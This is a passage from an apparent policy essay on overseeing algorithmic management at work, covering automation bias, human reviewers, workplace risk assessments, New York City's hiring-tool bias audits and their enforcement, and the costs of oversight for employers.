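People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students using it responded to 59 per cent of the problems, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such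 policies expect of them. Green also warned that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable.

Reviewers can err by overruling software as well as by trusting it. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations got workers who left sooner.

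Reviewers catch errors in some conditions. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families and could compare it with the score.

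This suggests that a reviewer needs information the software doesn't have, and the time and authority to act on it. A manager who can listen to a call meets those conditions. A supervisor who knows that Denise spent two weeks on bulky goods does too, if the company lets the supervisor take that into account. Uber's risk staff, who never spoke to the drivers in person, probably didn't meet them.

Even a good reviewer runs out of time when mistakes are frequent. Suppose sentiment software wrongly marks down 10 per cent of calls by an agent with a strong regional accent. If the agent takes 630 calls a month, 63 of them would need correcting. At five minutes each, the corrections would take more than five hours a month, or about 79 hours for a team of 15 such agents, which is roughly half a manager's working month. It would make more sense to test the software on accents once and stop using the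 scores for pay until it passes.

A rota or pick rate may contain no mistake for a reviewer to find, and a person reviewing an individual case can rarely change the setting that causes the harm.

### Risk assessments and audits

An assessment or audit can examine the settings directly. Sweden already requires something close to this under its general health and safety rules, which cover changes at work whether or not they involve AI. According to a report by Region Stockholm, the capital's regional authority, employers must assess the risks when they plan changes and deal with any they identify. If they lack the necessary expertise, they must bring it in from outside, for example from an occupational health service.

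A duty to assess doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Nordic survey found higher workload and stress under algorithmic management even though it covered Sweden, where this duty applies. The survey doesn't show how many of the employers had done an assessment, or what would have happened without one.

Evidence on outside inspection is better. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in hazardous industries in California, comparing those chosen at random for a safety inspection with similar ones that were not chosen. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors were looking for ordinary dangers such as unguarded machines. A pick rate would probably be harder for them to judge, because there is no agreed safe maximum.

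New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the closest thing to a test of algorithm audits. Employers that use an automated tool to help with hiring or promotion must have it checked for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Legislators usually regard decisions of this kind as the most serious.

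The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 25 and 15 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the tool, though the figure might hurt the employer in a discrimination case.

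For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers were no doubt not covered by the law, but outsiders can't tell which. New York City's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

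Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the state's auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part in the decision.

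Pickers at least know they have a target, so they would be better able to complain if an audit were missing. But a bias audit would be the wrong kind of audit for them. If a pick rate wears out men and women equally, every impact ratio is 1.0 and the tool passes. An audit of a rota or a target would need to count things such as late changes, missed breaks and injuries.

### Costs and employers' objections

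Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) found in *Contested Transparency*, using data on more than 21,000 European workplaces, that those with employee representation were more likely to use digital monitoring than those without it. Employers often worry about the opposite, that giving workers a say will keep useful technology out. Many countries grant representation rights only above a certain number of staff, and when the researchers compared firms close to those thresholds, they again found that representation increased the use of monitoring. They suggest that workers object less to monitoring when representatives can stop managers from misusing it.

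This ought to reassure employers more than workers, since it means that representation brings in more of the software that many workers dislike.

Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on worker participation more broadly, looking at European laws that give workers seats on boards or a say through works councils. They concluded in 2022 that these laws have zero or small positive effects on both firms and workers. Their findings give little support to employers who predict serious damage or to unions that expect large gains from a right to be consulted.

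Employers would also lose something if oversight led them to drop tools that work. Managers in the OECD survey often said the software improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They are not impartial about tools that make their work easier, but some of the benefit is probably real, as it was for the Gap managers who wrote their rotas faster.

The administrative cost per worker depends heavily on the size of the firm. Suppose a yearly assessment of the rota and the target takes a manager three days and two workers' representatives a day each. At €30 an hour, those 40 hours cost €1,200. In Denise's warehouse this is €15 a picker, against the €448 she lost in one month. In a café with four staff it is €300 each, and the owner can see from behind the counter whether the rota is causing trouble.

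Testing would cost small firms less if the vendor did part of it once for all its customers, including measuring how often its scheduling software changes shifts at short notice under typical settings. Each employer would still have to check its own settings, because the vendor doesn't know how many items an hour the employer requires or how many of them are bulky.
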